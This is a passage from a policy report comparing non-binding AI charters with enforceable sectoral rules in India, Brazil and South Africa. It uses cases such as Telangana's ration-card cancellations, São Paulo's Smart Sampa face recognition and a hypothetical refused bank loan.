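Telangana cancelled 1,861,171 ration cards from 2014 onward, according to a government affidavit reported in The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown*. The state's Samagra Vedika system cannot have caused all of these cancellations, because they began two years before it was introduced and officials also used Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, to remove duplicates. Families received no notice under either method.

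SQ Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, challenged the ration card cancellations in court. The Telangana High Court dismissed the case because the Covid lockdown had ended. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) called that ruling a "cryptic order" and told the state to check all the cancelled cards through field visits. It noted the complaint that cardholders had never had a hearing. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* adds that the judges asked the state's top civil servant to explain how people had lost a statutory right to food.

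The state received 491,899 applications for rechecking. By July 2022, the latest date for which figures are public, it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center treats that 7.5% as a minimum rate of wrongful rejection and contrasts it with the state's claim that the software linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases.

The two figures measure different things, because the 7.5% is a share only of families who applied for a recheck, and families who knew they were eligible were more likely to apply. About three quarters of the families whose cards were cancelled did not apply. Some of them had probably been ineligible, but others may have moved, died or never heard of the recheck. If the same rate held for the applications still waiting, about 37,000 families in total would get their cards back, or roughly 2% of those who lost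 them. Even a low error rate is serious at this scale, because each error can leave a poor family without cheap rice for years.

The state defends the software by arguing that the old system was worse. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in its IT department, said in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. Posidex Technologies, the company that built Samagra Vedika, advertises that it can save a state "a few hundred crores" a year, or several billion rupees. Corruption in Indian food distribution is well documented, so the aim is reasonable. But neither the state nor the company has published data to support the claimed savings. Any such figure would also be misleading unless it excluded wrongful cancellations, since withholding rice from an eligible family lowers spending as much as withholding it from a fraudster. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International,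 argues that the system's cost gives governments a reason to look for more fraud and tolerate more false matches.

Nobody outside government has been able to check the software. The IT department refused a freedom of information request for the source code because Posidex had rights over it. NITI Aayog's voluntary principles had called for transparency, but the Supreme Court could rely instead on the right to food and the complaint that families had received no hearing.

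The result was limited. In November 2023 the High Court found that two women who had sued were eligible, but they still had to wait until the state issued new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. When Telangana invited new applications, it used the same technology to assess them (South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024)). The court had ordered the state to correct its past decisions but had not ordered it to test or replace the software behind them.

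### The case against face recognition in Hyderabad

Masood also brought India's first court challenge to police face recognition, according to Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*. Police had stopped him in Hyderabad during a lockdown, told him to take off his mask and photographed him without giving a reason. He sent the police commissioner a legal notice and, as The Record reports, got no answer. He then asked the Telangana High Court to stop the police from using the technology. In January 2022 the court asked the state to respond to his argument that no valid law allowed its use (Bar and Bench's *Telangana High Court notice to State on plea*).

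The argument rests on the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 ruling that privacy is a fundamental right. Under that ruling, the state may interfere with privacy only if a law permits it, the aim is legitimate and the measure is proportionate. *Hyderabad Police justify facial recognition surveillance, top cop denies using it* (Jha, 2023) reports that the commissioner replied that the system was entirely legal and that police did not use it covertly. He said it compared the faces of suspects and people moving "under suspicious circumstances" with a database.

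South First's *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance* reports that the police cited statutes on collecting data from prisoners and convicted people, and a Delhi case in which judges accepted face recognition for finding missing children. Neither fits Masood well, an adult on his way home whom the police had not accused of anything. Finding missing children is the strongest use the police named, but it would not require photographing passers-by at a checkpoint.

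There is no known ruling on whether the system is lawful, almost five years after the court asked the state to respond. The food case moved faster once it reached the Supreme Court. It had two advantages: the families had lost something they were entitled to by statute, and the state's own records showed how many families there were. Someone whom police photograph and then send home has no comparable loss to show.

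### How Smart Sampa works and how often it is wrong

São Paulo's city government runs Smart Sampa, a camera network used to find wanted and missing people. AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026) calls it the largest AI face recognition system in Latin America and puts its running costs at about US$2 million a month. Many of the cameras belong to shops, companies and apartment buildings that have joined the scheme.

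The software compares each face with photographs of wanted people and raises an alert when the similarity passes a threshold, at first 90% and later 92%. An operator from the municipal guard then compares the two images, watches the video and checks that the arrest warrant is still active. If everything matches, a patrol stops the person. If the guards can't confirm the person's identity on the spot, the person goes to a police station, where officers may take fingerprints.

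The city of São Paulo has published results for two six-month periods, in its *Relatório de Transparência* and *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*.

| | Nov 2024 to May 2025 | May to Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Arrested on a valid warrant | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Taken to a station, then released | 82 | 129 |
| – because the warrant was out of date | 53 | 88 |
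| – because of a face recognition error or doubt | 23 | 36 |
| – because of faulty records | 6 | 5 |

More than 90% of the people stopped in the first year were wanted. *Facial Recognition*, a study in the journal of the public security department in the state of Goiás, reports that the rate of catching fugitives was 309 times higher with the technology than with ordinary stops. It also concludes that the software, databases and police procedures still need adjustment. This ratio shows that alerts are a good way to choose whom to stop, but it does not measure their effect on crime.

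Face recognition problems rose from 1.8% of stops to 2.7% in the second period, even though the city had raised the threshold to reduce errors. The city says this happened because the list of wanted faces had grown from about 80,000 to 172,000. This is plausible, because the software compares every passer-by with every face on the list. Suppose it wrongly matched two strangers once in a billion comparisons. With 80,000 faces, it would produce a false match for one passer-by in 12,500, and with 172,000 faces for one in about 5,800. A threshold that works for a short list may therefore be too low for a longer one.

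São Paulo's 92% threshold sets how similar two pictures must be for the software to report a match. It does not limit false positives, and Brazil's 2021 strategy left that limit unspecified. The published figures are not enough to calculate how often the software picks the wrong person, because they start with the people guards stopped and leave out the alerts that operators dismissed.

The city states that nobody was arrested because of a face recognition error, which is true only if being taken to a station and held for hours does not count as an arrest. AFP describes an 80-year-old man who spent hours in custody in December 2025 because the system had wrongly matched him to a rapist. A month earlier, armed police entered a mental health centre during a therapy session and handcuffed a patient whose warrant was no longer valid. The city blames the courts for outdated warrants, which is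 fair in that it does not control the national warrant database. But after the first 53 cases, the city knew how often the database was wrong. Half of the outdated warrants in the second period were for unpaid child support, a civil matter, and guards could have confirmed those with the court before sending a patrol.

The city defends Smart Sampa by citing the number of people it has caught. In October 2026 it reported 3,629 captured fugitives and 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act (Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão* (2026)). The fugitive count is good evidence for the system because each person had a warrant, but the arrest count is weaker evidence because ordinary cameras can also show a crime in progress. City officials also cite a fall of nearly 15% in robberies in 2025, but nobody can tell how much of it the system caused without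 a comparison with similar places that lacked it.

### Who gets stopped

The usual source for the racial pattern is a survey by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a Brazilian research network, covering 151 people detained through face recognition in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba. Brasil de Fato reports that 90.5% of those whose colour the researchers could establish were Black. The sample is small and predates Smart Sampa. The survey also cannot separate biased software from biased policing, because a perfectly accurate system would reproduce any racial pattern in the list of wanted people.

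São Paulo's own figures are less extreme but incomplete. The city had no record of colour for 59% of the people arrested in the first period and 49% in the second. Of those arrested in the second period whose colour was recorded, 58% were Black or mixed-race, two groups that Brazilian statistics usually combine.

The better test of the software is whether it misidentifies some groups more often than others. Of the 36 people released over face recognition problems in the second period, the city knew the colour of only nine: four white, four mixed-race and one Black. That is too few to draw conclusions from. The city says it takes this information from warrants, which the courts fill in. But the police formally identify everyone who reaches a station, so they could ask people their colour and record it. Orlando Morando, the city's security secretary, told AFP that Smart Sampa "has no prejudice",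 but neither he nor his critics can test that claim without those records.

Mistaken stops also happen outside São Paulo. Brasil de Fato reports that police put a man named Natan in a patrol car near Bonsucesso station in Rio de Janeiro. They eventually showed him the photograph that had prompted the stop, which was of someone else. Natan filmed part of the incident and had a lawyer friend to advise him by phone, help that most people could not count on.

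### Auditors, judges and a leaked password list

São Paulo's municipal audit court halted the Smart Sampa camera tender in December 2022, before the city had bought anything, and let it proceed the following April after the city answered 35 points. A city councillor then sued over the risk of racial discrimination. On 18 May 2023 a judge suspended the tender, citing data protection law and a "serious threat to fundamental rights", but an appeal judge lifted the suspension within days because she saw no evidence that the cameras would reinforce discrimination (J1 Diário). Opponents could only have obtained such evidence about this system once it was in use.

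The tender documents described unauthorised access to personal data as highly probable. On 20 October 2026 the news site UOL revealed that 181 usernames and passwords had been in a public online repository for about 11 months. Outsiders could use them to watch feeds from more than 58,000 cameras, including some in nurseries and hospitals, and to look up people and number plates, according to Crobelatti (2026), in *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa*. They could also add data to the system. The city denied any security failure and removed an employee from duty (Lima (2026), in *Prefeitura afasta funcionário após vazamento de dados do Smart Sampa*).

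Other public bodies reacted quickly once journalists had published the story:

- State prosecutors said the same day that they would investigate (O Tempo's *MP vai investigar falha de segurança no Smart Sampa; entenda o caso* (2026)). The companies that manage the cameras could face a fine of 58 million reais, according to Souza (2026), in *Smart Sampa*, or about five months of the programme's running costs.
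- On 28 October the National Human Rights Council, a federal body, called for the system's suspension. It cited its own 2025 resolution on face recognition, which requires secure access, records of who used the system and proper supervision.
- In early November the city opened an inquiry after UOL reported that another flaw had exposed 17,000 cameras for five days (Alves (2026), in *Prefeitura de SP abre investigação sobre vazamento de dados sigilosos*).
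- The police had opened their own inquiry by 13 November (Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026)).

The council's resolution is far more specific than Brazil's AI strategy, and council officials could list the articles they thought the city had broken. But the council could not switch the cameras off itself, so it had to ask prosecutors to go to court. No suspension was publicly known by early December.

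The city has also become less open. In October 2026 the Prefeitura de São Paulo website for the programme still had only the two transparency reports, so the public had no error figures for the period after November 2025. The São Paulo state government was less open from the start. Its military police used a separate surveillance system, Muralha, before any decree governed it, and the governor issued one only after reporters had asked about it (Brasil de Fato).

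Lawsuits achieved more on the São Paulo metro, where ViaQuatro, the private operator of Line 4, had used cameras to analyse passengers' faces for advertising. The consumer group Idec sued, and in May 2021 a judge ordered the company to pay 100,000 reais in collective damages. The central question was whether ViaQuatro could analyse passengers' faces without their consent, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). Idec, prosecutors and public defenders appealed, and two years after the first ruling a higher court raised the damages to 500,000 reais (Idec, 2023).

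In a second case, public defenders and others sued the state-owned metro company over a planned system. The judge at the Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo (2022) barred the company from running face recognition on passengers but let it install the equipment, and the company appealed. ViaQuatro was easier to challenge because the data protection law's exemption for public security does not cover advertising.

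### South Africa: a grant system and a private camera network

There is less evidence from South Africa, with no known public figures on police face recognition comparable to São Paulo's and no known court ruling on whether it is lawful. The best-documented automated system there checks applications for the Social Relief of Distress grant, a monthly payment of 370 rand to unemployed adults that reaches more than eight million people. It uses fixed rules and no machine learning. The social security agency checks each applicant against other government databases, looks at their bank account, and refuses anyone whose incoming money exceeds a low limit.

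As in Telangana, the checks can rely on a crude proxy for need. Money that a relative sends someone to pass on for a funeral can look like income. The government defended the checks as a way to keep a limited budget for people with nothing else. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria sided with two campaign groups and struck down parts of the rules, including the online-only application and the broad definition of income. The government sought leave to appeal, which normally suspends such an order.

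Unlike the systems in Telangana and São Paulo, this one belonged to the same national government that had published an AI framework. The framework, released five months before the judgment, called for fairness and human control of technology. The government could have told its own agency to let staff review disputed refusals. Instead, applicants had to go to court, where they relied on the constitutional right to social assistance.

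The main camera network in Johannesburg belongs to a private company, Vumacam, which sells access to security firms. Its software reads number plates and can alert operators to unusual movement, but the company has said it does not use face recognition. In 2020 the city's roads agency stopped processing Vumacam's applications for more cameras, partly over privacy concerns. Vumacam sued, and the High Court ordered the agency to deal with the applications. The case was about permits, so the ruling did not decide what the software may do. The provincial government has since arranged to use the cameras for policing, but it has not published figures on mistaken stops that can be compared with São Paulo's.

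Someone who challenged police face recognition in South Africa would have a useful precedent. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled in favour of amaBhungane, a group of investigative journalists, and held that the state's mass interception of communications was unlawful because no statute authorised it. By the same reasoning, the police would need a law that lets them scan faces in public, and a policy framework would not be enough.

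## How the charters compare with binding sectoral rules

A refused bank loan is a fair test for comparing the charters with binding sectoral rules, because lending is among the better regulated fields in all three countries. Suppose a woman applies for a loan through a large private bank's app in December 2026, and software refuses her within seconds. Her brother, who has the same income and debts, got the same loan there a week earlier. She suspects that the software treats women worse.

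### A refused loan in three countries

The charters give almost no help to a customer who wants to challenge a bank's use of AI. India's Guidelines advise firms to produce fair outcomes and run a complaints channel, but she could have complained to the bank without them. Brazil's 2021 strategy and South Africa's 2024 framework contain no procedure for individuals. None of the three charters sets a deadline for the bank or exposes it to anything worse than bad publicity, so the rest of her case depends on binding rules.

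In India, a woman refused a loan would first ask the bank for its reasons. Under the Reserve Bank's fair practices code, which long predates its work on AI, banks are to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing and not discriminate by sex, caste or religion. If she had used an app that matches borrowers with several lenders, the digital lending directions of the Reserve Bank of India (2025) would also let her see which lenders had not matched her, though not why. The bank is fully liable for what such an app does on its behalf. She would then complain to the bank and allow it 30 days to reply.

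A complainant who is still dissatisfied has 90 days to go to the ombudsman under a scheme that the Reserve Bank of India (2026) brought into force on 1 July. The scheme covers people who apply for a service as well as existing customers. The bank complained about has 15 days to respond, so if it uses all its time at both stages, the ombudsman receives its side of the case after about six weeks. The ombudsman can award up to 3 million rupees for consequential loss and up to another 300,000 for lost time, expenses and distress.

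The scheme excludes "matters related to commercial judgment or decision" but does not define the phrase, and a bank would argue that it covers refusing a loan. Excluded complaints fail without any examination of their merits. She might do better to complain that the bank never explained the refusal, but even if she won, she might get a letter and some compensation without a fresh decision on the loan.

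Her other Indian options are weaker. The Data Protection Board has no members, and the duty to use accurate data does not take effect until May 2027. The constitutional ban on sex discrimination binds the state, so she could invoke it against a state-owned bank but would struggle to do so against a private one.

In Brazil she can demand more from the bank itself. Article 20 of the data protection law entitles her to a review of the decision, though not to a human reviewer, and to the criteria behind it. *Súmula 550* (2015), a summary of settled case law from the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), adds a right to ask which personal information went into a credit score and where it came from. Article 20 sets no deadline for the bank's answer, but a bank that withholds the criteria risks an audit by the ANPD.

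She can also sue, as many Brazilians do. *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,555 rulings from October 2024 to October 2025 that applied the data protection law in some depth. The right to a review came up in 230 of them, more than any other individual right in the law, and 94 of those cases concerned credit scores or credit registers. The counts are approximate because the researchers used AI to extract much of the information, with a reported accuracy above 90%.

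Those numbers are less encouraging for her than they look, because judges in the credit cases often cited article 20 but decided the dispute on the rights to see, correct or delete data. Those rights do little for her if the bank's data about her are accurate.

The ruling closest to her situation involved a woman in the state of Minas Gerais who had booked a rental car online. The company confirmed the booking but turned her away at the counter because of an "internal data analysis", then claimed that the data protection law prevented it from explaining. In September 2025 a judge held that the law required an explanation and awarded her compensation. She had filed the claim in 2023, so a first ruling took about two years.

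The loan applicant should put her request for a review in writing, because some judges have rejected compensation claims from people who could not prove they had asked for a review. She may also have to prove harm. In 2025 two panels of the Superior Court of Justice disagreed on whether the misuse of ordinary personal data justifies damages without such proof. The bank may have to pay her damages, and the ANPD could fine it up to 50 million reais.

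South Africa's rules fit her suspicion best because its credit law explicitly covers discrimination. The *National Credit Act, 2005* (Government Gazette, 2006) entitles her to a written reason and forbids lenders to discriminate unfairly, "directly or indirectly", when they assess applicants. The ban on indirect discrimination matters if the software relies on something like part-time work instead of sex itself. The Act lets the bank refuse loans on reasonable commercial grounds, so the dispute would be about whether relying on part-time work was fair.

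She can go straight to an equality court, which can award damages and order the bank to stop discriminating, or complain to the National Credit Regulator, which must pass the complaint to that court if it appears valid. If the bank ignores a request for reasons from someone it knew to be historically disadvantaged, such as a Black South African, the court may treat its silence as evidence of discrimination.

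Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act offers another route, through the Information Regulator. This could be slow, because the Regulator's 2023 fine against the justice department is still in dispute. The bank faces a larger risk under the credit law, because the National Credit Regulator can impose conditions on its registration after repeated breaches. It could cancel the registration only with the consent of the authority that licensed the bank.

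In all three countries, the refused applicant has little evidence of a pattern. In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, anyone with the bank's records could see the gap in approval rates, but the 600 women it refused had no way to see it. Her brother's loan is suggestive, though their applications may differ in ways neither knows about. She needs someone with the power to inspect the records, because the South African inference from silence helps only if the bank fails to answer.

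### Scope, duties and enforcement compared

| Instrument | Scope | Precision of duty | Enforcer | Sanction | Redress | Known enforcement on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **India:** AI Governance Guidelines | All AI | Low | None | None | Complaint to the firm | None possible |
| Synthetic media rules | Platforms and tools for AI images, video and audio | High for removal, lower for labels | Officials and courts | Loss of legal protection | Fast removal | Mass removals; no known penalty over labels |
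| SEBI's AI clause | Securities firms | Clear on who is responsible, not on fairness | SEBI | Fine or suspension | Complaint to SEBI | None known |
| **Brazil:** AI strategy of 2021 | All AI | Very low | None | None | None | None possible |
| Data protection law | Personal data in most fields | Medium | ANPD and courts | Fine, suspension or ban | Review and damages | Orders against Meta and Tools for Humanity; 230 rulings on reviews |
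| Electoral AI rules | Campaigns and platforms | High | Electoral courts | Loss of candidacy or office | Removal | Removal orders; no reliable totals |
| **South Africa:** AI policy framework | All AI | Very low | None | None | None | None possible |
| Data protection law, section 71 | Automated profiling in most fields | Medium | Information Regulator and courts | Fine only if a notice is ignored | Chance to respond; damages | None known |
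| National Credit Act | Lending | High on banned factors | Equality courts and credit regulator | Damages; conditions on registration | Reasons and damages | None known |
| Lawyers' duty not to mislead | Legal practice | High | Courts and Legal Practice Council | Costs or discipline | Corrected court record | Referrals and a costs order |

The charters have the widest scope but impose the weakest duties. Yet binding rules with vague duties have sometimes led to no more visible enforcement than the charters. There is no known penalty under SEBI's clause or under the eight AI principles that Brazil's telecoms regulator made binding. Authorities have acted more readily when they could prove a breach without judging whether a model was fair, as with the citation of an invented court case or Meta's failure to notify its Brazilian users properly. The credit law is an exception. It specifies which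 factors are banned, but no AI case under it is known. Lenders may be obeying it, or applicants may not know they have a claim.

### Where sectoral rules fall short

People whom software rejects for a job have fewer options than those it rejects for a loan. All three countries prohibit some discrimination in recruitment, but none has an employment regulator that supervises hiring software the way a central bank supervises lenders. Rejected applicants therefore have to rely on general data protection law. IT Edge News' *South Africa AI in the workplace POPIA considerations* identifies section 71 of POPIA as the provision most directly relevant to personnel decisions by AI. India's data protection law will not give rejected applicants a right to an explanation, even after its main duties take effect.

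Brazil's court rulings are the best evidence of what a general law can achieve in such a field. About a third of the article 20 rulings that Silva and colleagues studied came from labour courts, mostly in claims by drivers and couriers whose accounts an app had closed. In 2024 the Superior Court of Justice ruled that a platform may suspend a driver immediately if there is a risk to users, but must then give its reasons and let the driver contest them. In August 2025 a labour court went further, recognising a driver as an employee and finding the automated dismissal unlawful. Other judges have refused compensation because the worker had not first asked the platform for a review. These workers knew they had lost an account, but a job applicant whose CV is discarded by a program may never learn that one was used.

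Sectoral rules can also miss a harm when technology changes who can cause it. In an example from the Guidelines, Indian law bans clinics from revealing the sex of a foetus, to prevent sex-selective abortion, but AI models that analyse radiology images could be misused to identify it (quoted in Bahukhandi, 2026, *AI Regulation In India*). The drafting committee wanted the government to review that law urgently, along with the gaps in finance.

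General-purpose models are a larger problem because one model may serve a bank, a hospital and a political campaign. A securities regulator or a medical council usually has authority only over the broker or doctor who uses the model, not the company that built it. If the model has a fault, several regulators may each investigate the consequences without being able to order the company to fix it.

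*Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector* (Hlophe and Mabetha, 2025), a joint study by the country's two financial authorities, warns that many financial institutions may come to depend on a few AI suppliers. A cyberattack or breakdown at one supplier could then hit several banks at once. Rules that make each bank responsible for its own suppliers are useful, but they do not limit how many banks choose the same supplier.

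A single firm may face several overlapping rules. A South African bank that refuses a loan may have to give the applicant a "dominant reason" under credit law and the "underlying logic" under data protection law. Different regulators enforce the two laws, and a one-sentence explanation that satisfies the credit regulator may be too short for the data protection regulator. The data protection law also restricts the use of information about race, which the bank would need in order to check whether its model disadvantages Black applicants. The law allows some uses that protect disadvantaged groups, but a cautious compliance officer might still decide not to run the check.

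The two aims can also conflict in a model's design. Hlophe and Mabetha warn that a lender may exclude people by using their location or type of phone as a proxy for risk. Yet the Financial Sector Conduct Authority, one of the same two authorities, argues in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to an international consultation, that scoring people on alternative data could bring previously excluded consumers into the formal financial system. A ban on all such data would prevent some discrimination but also keep out borrowers who have no credit history. A regulator would have to test which data predict repayment and whom they exclude, which a financial authority can do more easily than a general AI office.

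### Do the charters work indirectly?

A charter can matter without being enforceable if judges, regulators or companies use it to interpret rules that are enforceable. There is little evidence of this in the three countries. The main rulings on public algorithms rested on other law: the right to food for Telangana's ration cards, privacy and consumer law for the São Paulo metro cameras, and the right to social assistance for South Africa's grants. A judge could cite a charter as evidence of what a careful organisation does, but the courts had stronger law to rely on in each of these cases.

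Article 40 of Brazil's telecoms rules, which the law firm TozziniFreire calls groundbreaking, is the country's best candidate for a binding rule based on its 2021 AI strategy. However, there is no clear sign that the regulator took the article's eight principles from the strategy. Fairness and transparency also appear in the OECD's principles and in the pending AI bill, so the strategy may not have influenced the text.

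The same caution applies to India's labelling rules. Bahukhandi sees them as advancing the government's "techno-legal" approach, which the Guidelines promote, because the rules require permanent metadata in synthetic media. But MeitY published the draft rules two weeks before it released the Guidelines. Both probably came from the same thinking inside the ministry. The best-established effect of the Guidelines so far is that MeitY created two of the bodies they proposed.

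Principles have spread more easily from one non-binding text to another. For example, the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 drew on the principles in the Indian Guidelines. According to Bahukhandi, 92 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration. In South Africa, Hlophe and Mabetha use the OECD's definition of AI and cite its principles on fairness and accountability. On that basis, they encourage financial firms to tell customers about AI decisions and let them challenge the result. The two authorities are considering guidance for the whole sector, so international soft law may yet shape how they supervise banks. For now, a bank that ignores this encouragement is in breach only if an existing binding rule covers the same conduct.

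India's ombudsman scheme offers a more promising route, because the ombudsman must consider the Reserve Bank of India's directions and guidelines to lenders, along with other relevant factors. If the Reserve Bank turned its committee's advice on AI into guidelines for lenders, a bank that ignored them would be in a weaker position when a customer complained, even though the guidelines carried no fine. MeitY's proposal to make platforms follow its advisories would have a similar effect online.

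Contracts could also bind suppliers to the charters' principles without a regulator. A ministry that buys software can require the supplier to test it for bias and refuse to pay if the supplier does not. Brazil's strategy suggested such a requirement but did not impose one. The law firm TozziniFreire advises clients to adopt internal AI policies based on transparency, non-discrimination and accountability while Congress debates the AI bill. This advice spreads the principles, but the firm presents them as emerging from the legal system as a whole, and clients probably follow it mainly because they expect binding rules.

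### A general AI law or more sectoral rules

The best argument for a general law is that people rejected by software should have the same rights in every industry. A common set of duties would cover hiring, general-purpose chatbots and future uses. It could also require developers to share their test results. Brokers and hospitals often cannot explain a model because they lack these results, so sharing them would make every sectoral rule easier to apply.

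Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law shows that a single right can work across sectors. Drivers, borrowers and a rejected car renter have all used its right to a review of automated decisions without waiting for a regulator for their own sector. But in cases that raise technical questions, such as credit scoring, judges have often relied on more familiar rights instead, because the article sets no standard for judging the model.

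Sectoral rules can address that weakness because a wrongful refusal means something different in lending, cancer screening and policing, and a regulator that knows the field can choose the measure of error that matters there. South Africa's credit law is more useful to a refused applicant than a general promise of fairness because parliament wrote it for lending. Sectoral authorities can also move faster. India made its synthetic media rules in four months, while Brazil's general bill has spent two years in the Chamber. If a court strikes down one sector's rule, the others survive, whereas a successful challenge to Brazil's proposed system for regulating AI could weaken enforcement in many fields.

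Cost is another, weaker objection to a general law. In the South African survey, 52% of banks but only 8% of non-bank lenders used AI, and Hlophe and Mabetha note that its expense may already favour large firms. Heavy legal duties could widen that gap. Legislators can avoid much of this by scaling the duties to the risk of the use and the size of the firm, as Brazil's bill partly does.

A general law may also be no more precise than a charter. In December 2025 Bharti Pardhi, a member of India's parliament, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill. According to Bahukhandi, it would create an ethics committee to recommend guidelines, monitor compliance and review cases of misuse or bias. Bills from individual members almost never pass in India, but this one illustrates the risk that parliament would give a committee legal status and still leave it to define "bias".

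The two approaches complement each other. A short general law could require notice, reasons, records and access to test results in every field, while the regulators of lending, medicine or telecoms decide how to measure fairness. Brazil's bill comes closest to this division. How urgently a country needs the general law depends on where its gaps are. In India, it would make the most difference to rejected job applicants, who have no regulator to turn to. Borrowers who are refused loans might gain more from one sentence in the ombudsman scheme stating that a refusal by software does not count as a commercial judgment.

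## Why the charters did not lead to enforcement

There are five common explanations for why India, Brazil and South Africa have AI principles that nobody enforces. More than one may be right, but each implies different evidence in the public record.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Governments never meant the charters to bind | Officials ruled out legal duties from the start and did not try to create them elsewhere |
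| Regulators lack money and skills | Enforcement fails most where it needs technical expertise |
| Governments compete for AI investment | Officials soften the rules that investors could escape by going to another country |
| Companies and foreign governments resist binding rules | Clauses disappear after someone objects to them |
| Governments copied principles without the machinery | The wording resembles foreign texts, but powers and budgets are missing |

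### What governments intended

None of the three governments gave its charter legal force, so the first explanation is true of the charters themselves. India was the most explicit about not wanting a law. In April 2023 its government told parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI" (Carnegie India, 2024). But the government's position was less settled than this statement suggests. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems, and a year later it issued the advisory that required permission for some models.

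The governments' intentions for the charters explain why nobody can be fined under one, but they don't explain why no binding law has followed. This explanation fits South Africa worst. Its communications department presented the 2024 framework as a first step towards a policy, regulations and possibly an act, so it intended to create binding rules at some point. In Brazil, the Senate had jurists working on binding duties within about a year of the 2021 strategy.

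### Money and skills

Some evidence from all three countries supports the second explanation. India's drafting committee acknowledged that regulatory capacity was limited. South Africa's policy process began in 2020, according to Malisa-van der Walt, and six years later the country still had no final policy.

The broadest data come from the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions between November 2023 and September 2025. Where a government had an active framework for a given policy area, there was evidence of implementation in 55% of cases overall and 45% in the Global South. In a foreword, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme attributes the Global South's low scores to structural conditions such as financing, infrastructure and a lack of technical staff who can evaluate AI.

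A shortage of technical skills does not explain Brazil's enforcement gap well. Its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts six days after the company's new privacy policy took effect. The electoral court wrote detailed rules on deepfakes, and Startupi noted in July 2026 that companies had to adapt to them immediately while the general AI bill was still pending. That bill has been waiting for a vote by deputies, which does not depend on technical staff. A skills shortage is also not a convincing reason for India's failure to appoint five people to its Data Protection Board.

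A regulator with few experts would also have reason to prefer simple binding rules, because it can easily check the size of an AI label but needs statisticians to judge whether a lending model is "fair". Weak capacity therefore explains poor drafting and unused powers better than it explains the decision to rely on broad principles.

### Competition for investment

Indian officials have been open about wanting investment. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* call growth, inclusive development, resilience and global competitiveness the "primary goal at this stage" and advise regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes". Between October and December 2025, Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced investments in India worth more than US$65 billion, although Amazon's share covers all its Indian businesses. In February 2026 the finance minister proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud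 companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres.

That same month, however, India cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to three. Google owns one of the largest of these platforms, so the government was evidently willing to impose stricter rules on a major investor when it cared enough about the harm.

Whether a rule deters investment depends partly on what it regulates. A company could avoid the copyright clauses of Brazil's AI bill by training its models abroad, but it would still have to meet the bill's duties on hiring software to keep its Brazilian customers.

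Brazilian industry has made the investment argument most forcefully against the AI bill's copyright clauses. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* reports that a coalition including the software association ABES and agribusiness groups wants Congress to remove the clauses or adopt the EU's approach, under which companies may train on protected works unless the creator objects. Brazil's bill would require payment on "reasonable" and "proportionate" terms without giving objective criteria for either. The coalition argues that this would undermine Redata, a programme of tax incentives for data centres, because companies have little reason to build them where training is too expensive. This argument is a reason to rewrite the copyright clauses, but the same bill contains the duties on hiring and medical software, so the dispute delays those duties too.

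The investment explanation fits South Africa least well. A government mainly worried about deterring investors would have been unlikely to publish a draft with seven new bodies and a compensation fund that companies might have to finance. In India the motive is well documented, but no public evidence establishes that a binding law would have driven away any particular investment.

### Pressure from companies and other governments

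Two episodes show how company pressure can work. In March 2024 Indian start-ups objected to the permission requirement for AI models, and MeitY dropped it within two weeks. In Brazil, the Senate's rapporteur removed limits on mass layoffs at the request of the industry confederation CNI. These cases are better evidence than a general complaint about lobbying because the objection, the official who responded and the resulting change are all known. The Senate still passed the Brazilian bill, so companies had more influence over its clauses than over whether it passed. The companies also had opponents, including musicians led by the singer Marisa Monte, who campaigned for the copyright clauses.

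None of the three countries has a lobbying disclosure law like the one in the United States, where lobbyists must report their clients and spending. The scarcity of lobbying evidence from South Africa is therefore only weak evidence that little lobbying took place there. Companies in India also have an official way to influence policy, since three of the six members of MeitY's expert committee on AI come from industry associations.

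Foreign pressure is harder to connect to AI rules. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil under Section 301, which allows tariffs in response to trade practices the US considers unfair. The investigation covers digital trade, including Brazil's treatment of American social media companies. India abolished a 6% tax on foreign companies' online advertising revenue in 2025 while negotiating with Washington over tariffs. Both cases suggest that regulating technology companies can expose a country to tariffs, but neither was about an AI law. Brazil's Chamber has since passed the digital markets bill, which would apply mainly to very large companies, many of them American. It is unclear why US pressure would have stopped the AI bill but not the digital markets bill.

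Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, makes a broader version of this argument in another foreword to the index. Adams and colleagues found that binding instruments covered 22% of the policy areas with an active framework in the Global South and 58% in the Global North. Dhar argues that poorer countries have little bargaining power because they must regulate technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace. He rejects the idea that the gap reflects a lack of skill.

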